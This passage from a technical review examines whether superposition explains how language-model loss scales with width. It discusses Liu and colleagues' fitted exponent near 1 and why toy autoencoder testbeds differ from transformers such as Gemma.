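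When the network stored only the common features, its loss came from the features it dropped and depended on how common they were. When it stored all the features, the loss came from overlaps between their directions. If far more than m unit vectors share m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√m. The directions of the most common features came close to this limit. The squared error depends on the squared overlap, so the predicted loss is proportional to 1/m.

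The trained networks matched this prediction. With 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions, where 1 means exact inverse proportion. The rule breaks down when frequencies are extremely unequal (α above about 1.5), and the loss then falls faster, with an exponent of roughly 2(α − 1).

To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature direction. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1. They measured the loss of four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) on four collections of text and fitted the formula

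L = C/m^a + L₀

where C and the exponent a are the same for all models. L₀ is the loss that remains however wide the model is, and it has a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of family and text. The fit therefore has 18 parameters. It gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to 1, although each is about two standard errors below it.

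This is a better test than a resemblance between plots, because the prediction could easily have failed. Still, the fit doesn't establish that superposition causes the decline in loss. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. In that theory, many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, which average out as the network grows. They consider it relevant mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary, but the exponent alone isn't enough to tell which theory is correct.

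Wider language models usually also have more layers, while the testbed has no transformer layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss from limited depth should fall at a similar rate, since good designs balance depth against width. If this assumption holds, superposition accounts for only part of the decline in loss.

The mean squared cosine between the unembedding vectors, a direct measure of their overlap, roughly followed 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. Random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, and m perpendicular bundles of identical directions have almost exactly that value when each bundle is large. The measurement therefore can't distinguish directions that are spread apart from directions in tight clusters.

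Liu and colleagues infer from the substantial length of every unembedding vector that language models represent all their tokens. But a token with a long vector can still be hard to distinguish from its neighbors, so vector length doesn't show that the model meets the recoverability condition in the definition of superposition. The most convincing test would be to vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same size and measure the loss, as the researchers did in the testbed.

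### How the testbeds differ from language models

Researchers decide what counts as a feature in a testbed, and they can be wrong even when they generate the data themselves. The forum post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* reported that SAEs learned combinations of a dataset's features. After a critic analyzed the data, the post's author conceded that the true features of the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not really learned combinations. With a language model, researchers have no generator to check their choice of features against. The scaling comparison, for example, counts tokens as features, although a model also represents properties that no single token expresses, such as the topic of a passage.

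Which features benefit from similar directions also depends on whether a network reconstructs its input or predicts the next token. Liu and colleagues give the example of "I like", which either "cats" or "dogs" can follow. A model that must give both words a high probability after "I like" benefits from similar unembedding vectors for them, even if they seldom appear in the same passage. By contrast, "New" and "York" often occur together, so similar directions would help a BOWS network. But next-token prediction favors different unembedding vectors for them, because "York" should be likely right after "New" and a second "New" should not.

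The ReLU autoencoder has a single bottleneck and therefore a single geometry. In Gemma, SAE directions were spread about as evenly in layer 24 as in layer 0, and much less evenly in between, so no single Gram matrix can describe all three layers. The effect of an overlap also changes with depth. In the autoencoder, each overlap between two directions directly causes interference. In a transformer, later layers have their own weights for reading the residual stream, so they can ignore a feature that overlaps with the one they use.

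Losing word order removes information that some of the observed shapes require. Gemma splits a year into separate digits, so 1735 and 1753 would have the same bag of tokens. Its activations for years form a curve in historical order, which the model can produce only by using the positions of the digits. The BOWS transformer received its words in order, but its training task did not require it to keep that order.

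Words also change their meaning with context, which a fixed direction for each word can't represent. Suppose "Georgia" refers to the US state in half of its uses and to the country in the other half, and that "Alabama" occurs near the state 20 times as often as chance would predict but never near the country. A table of word counts records a ratio of 10, which is wrong for both meanings, and a word vector based on those counts has the same error. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell the two meanings apart, as Gemma does with the month of May.

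Researchers could in principle apply the co-occurrence theory to counts of meanings instead of words. They would then need a way to identify each word's meaning in each passage, and they would no longer have features that anyone can check against the text.
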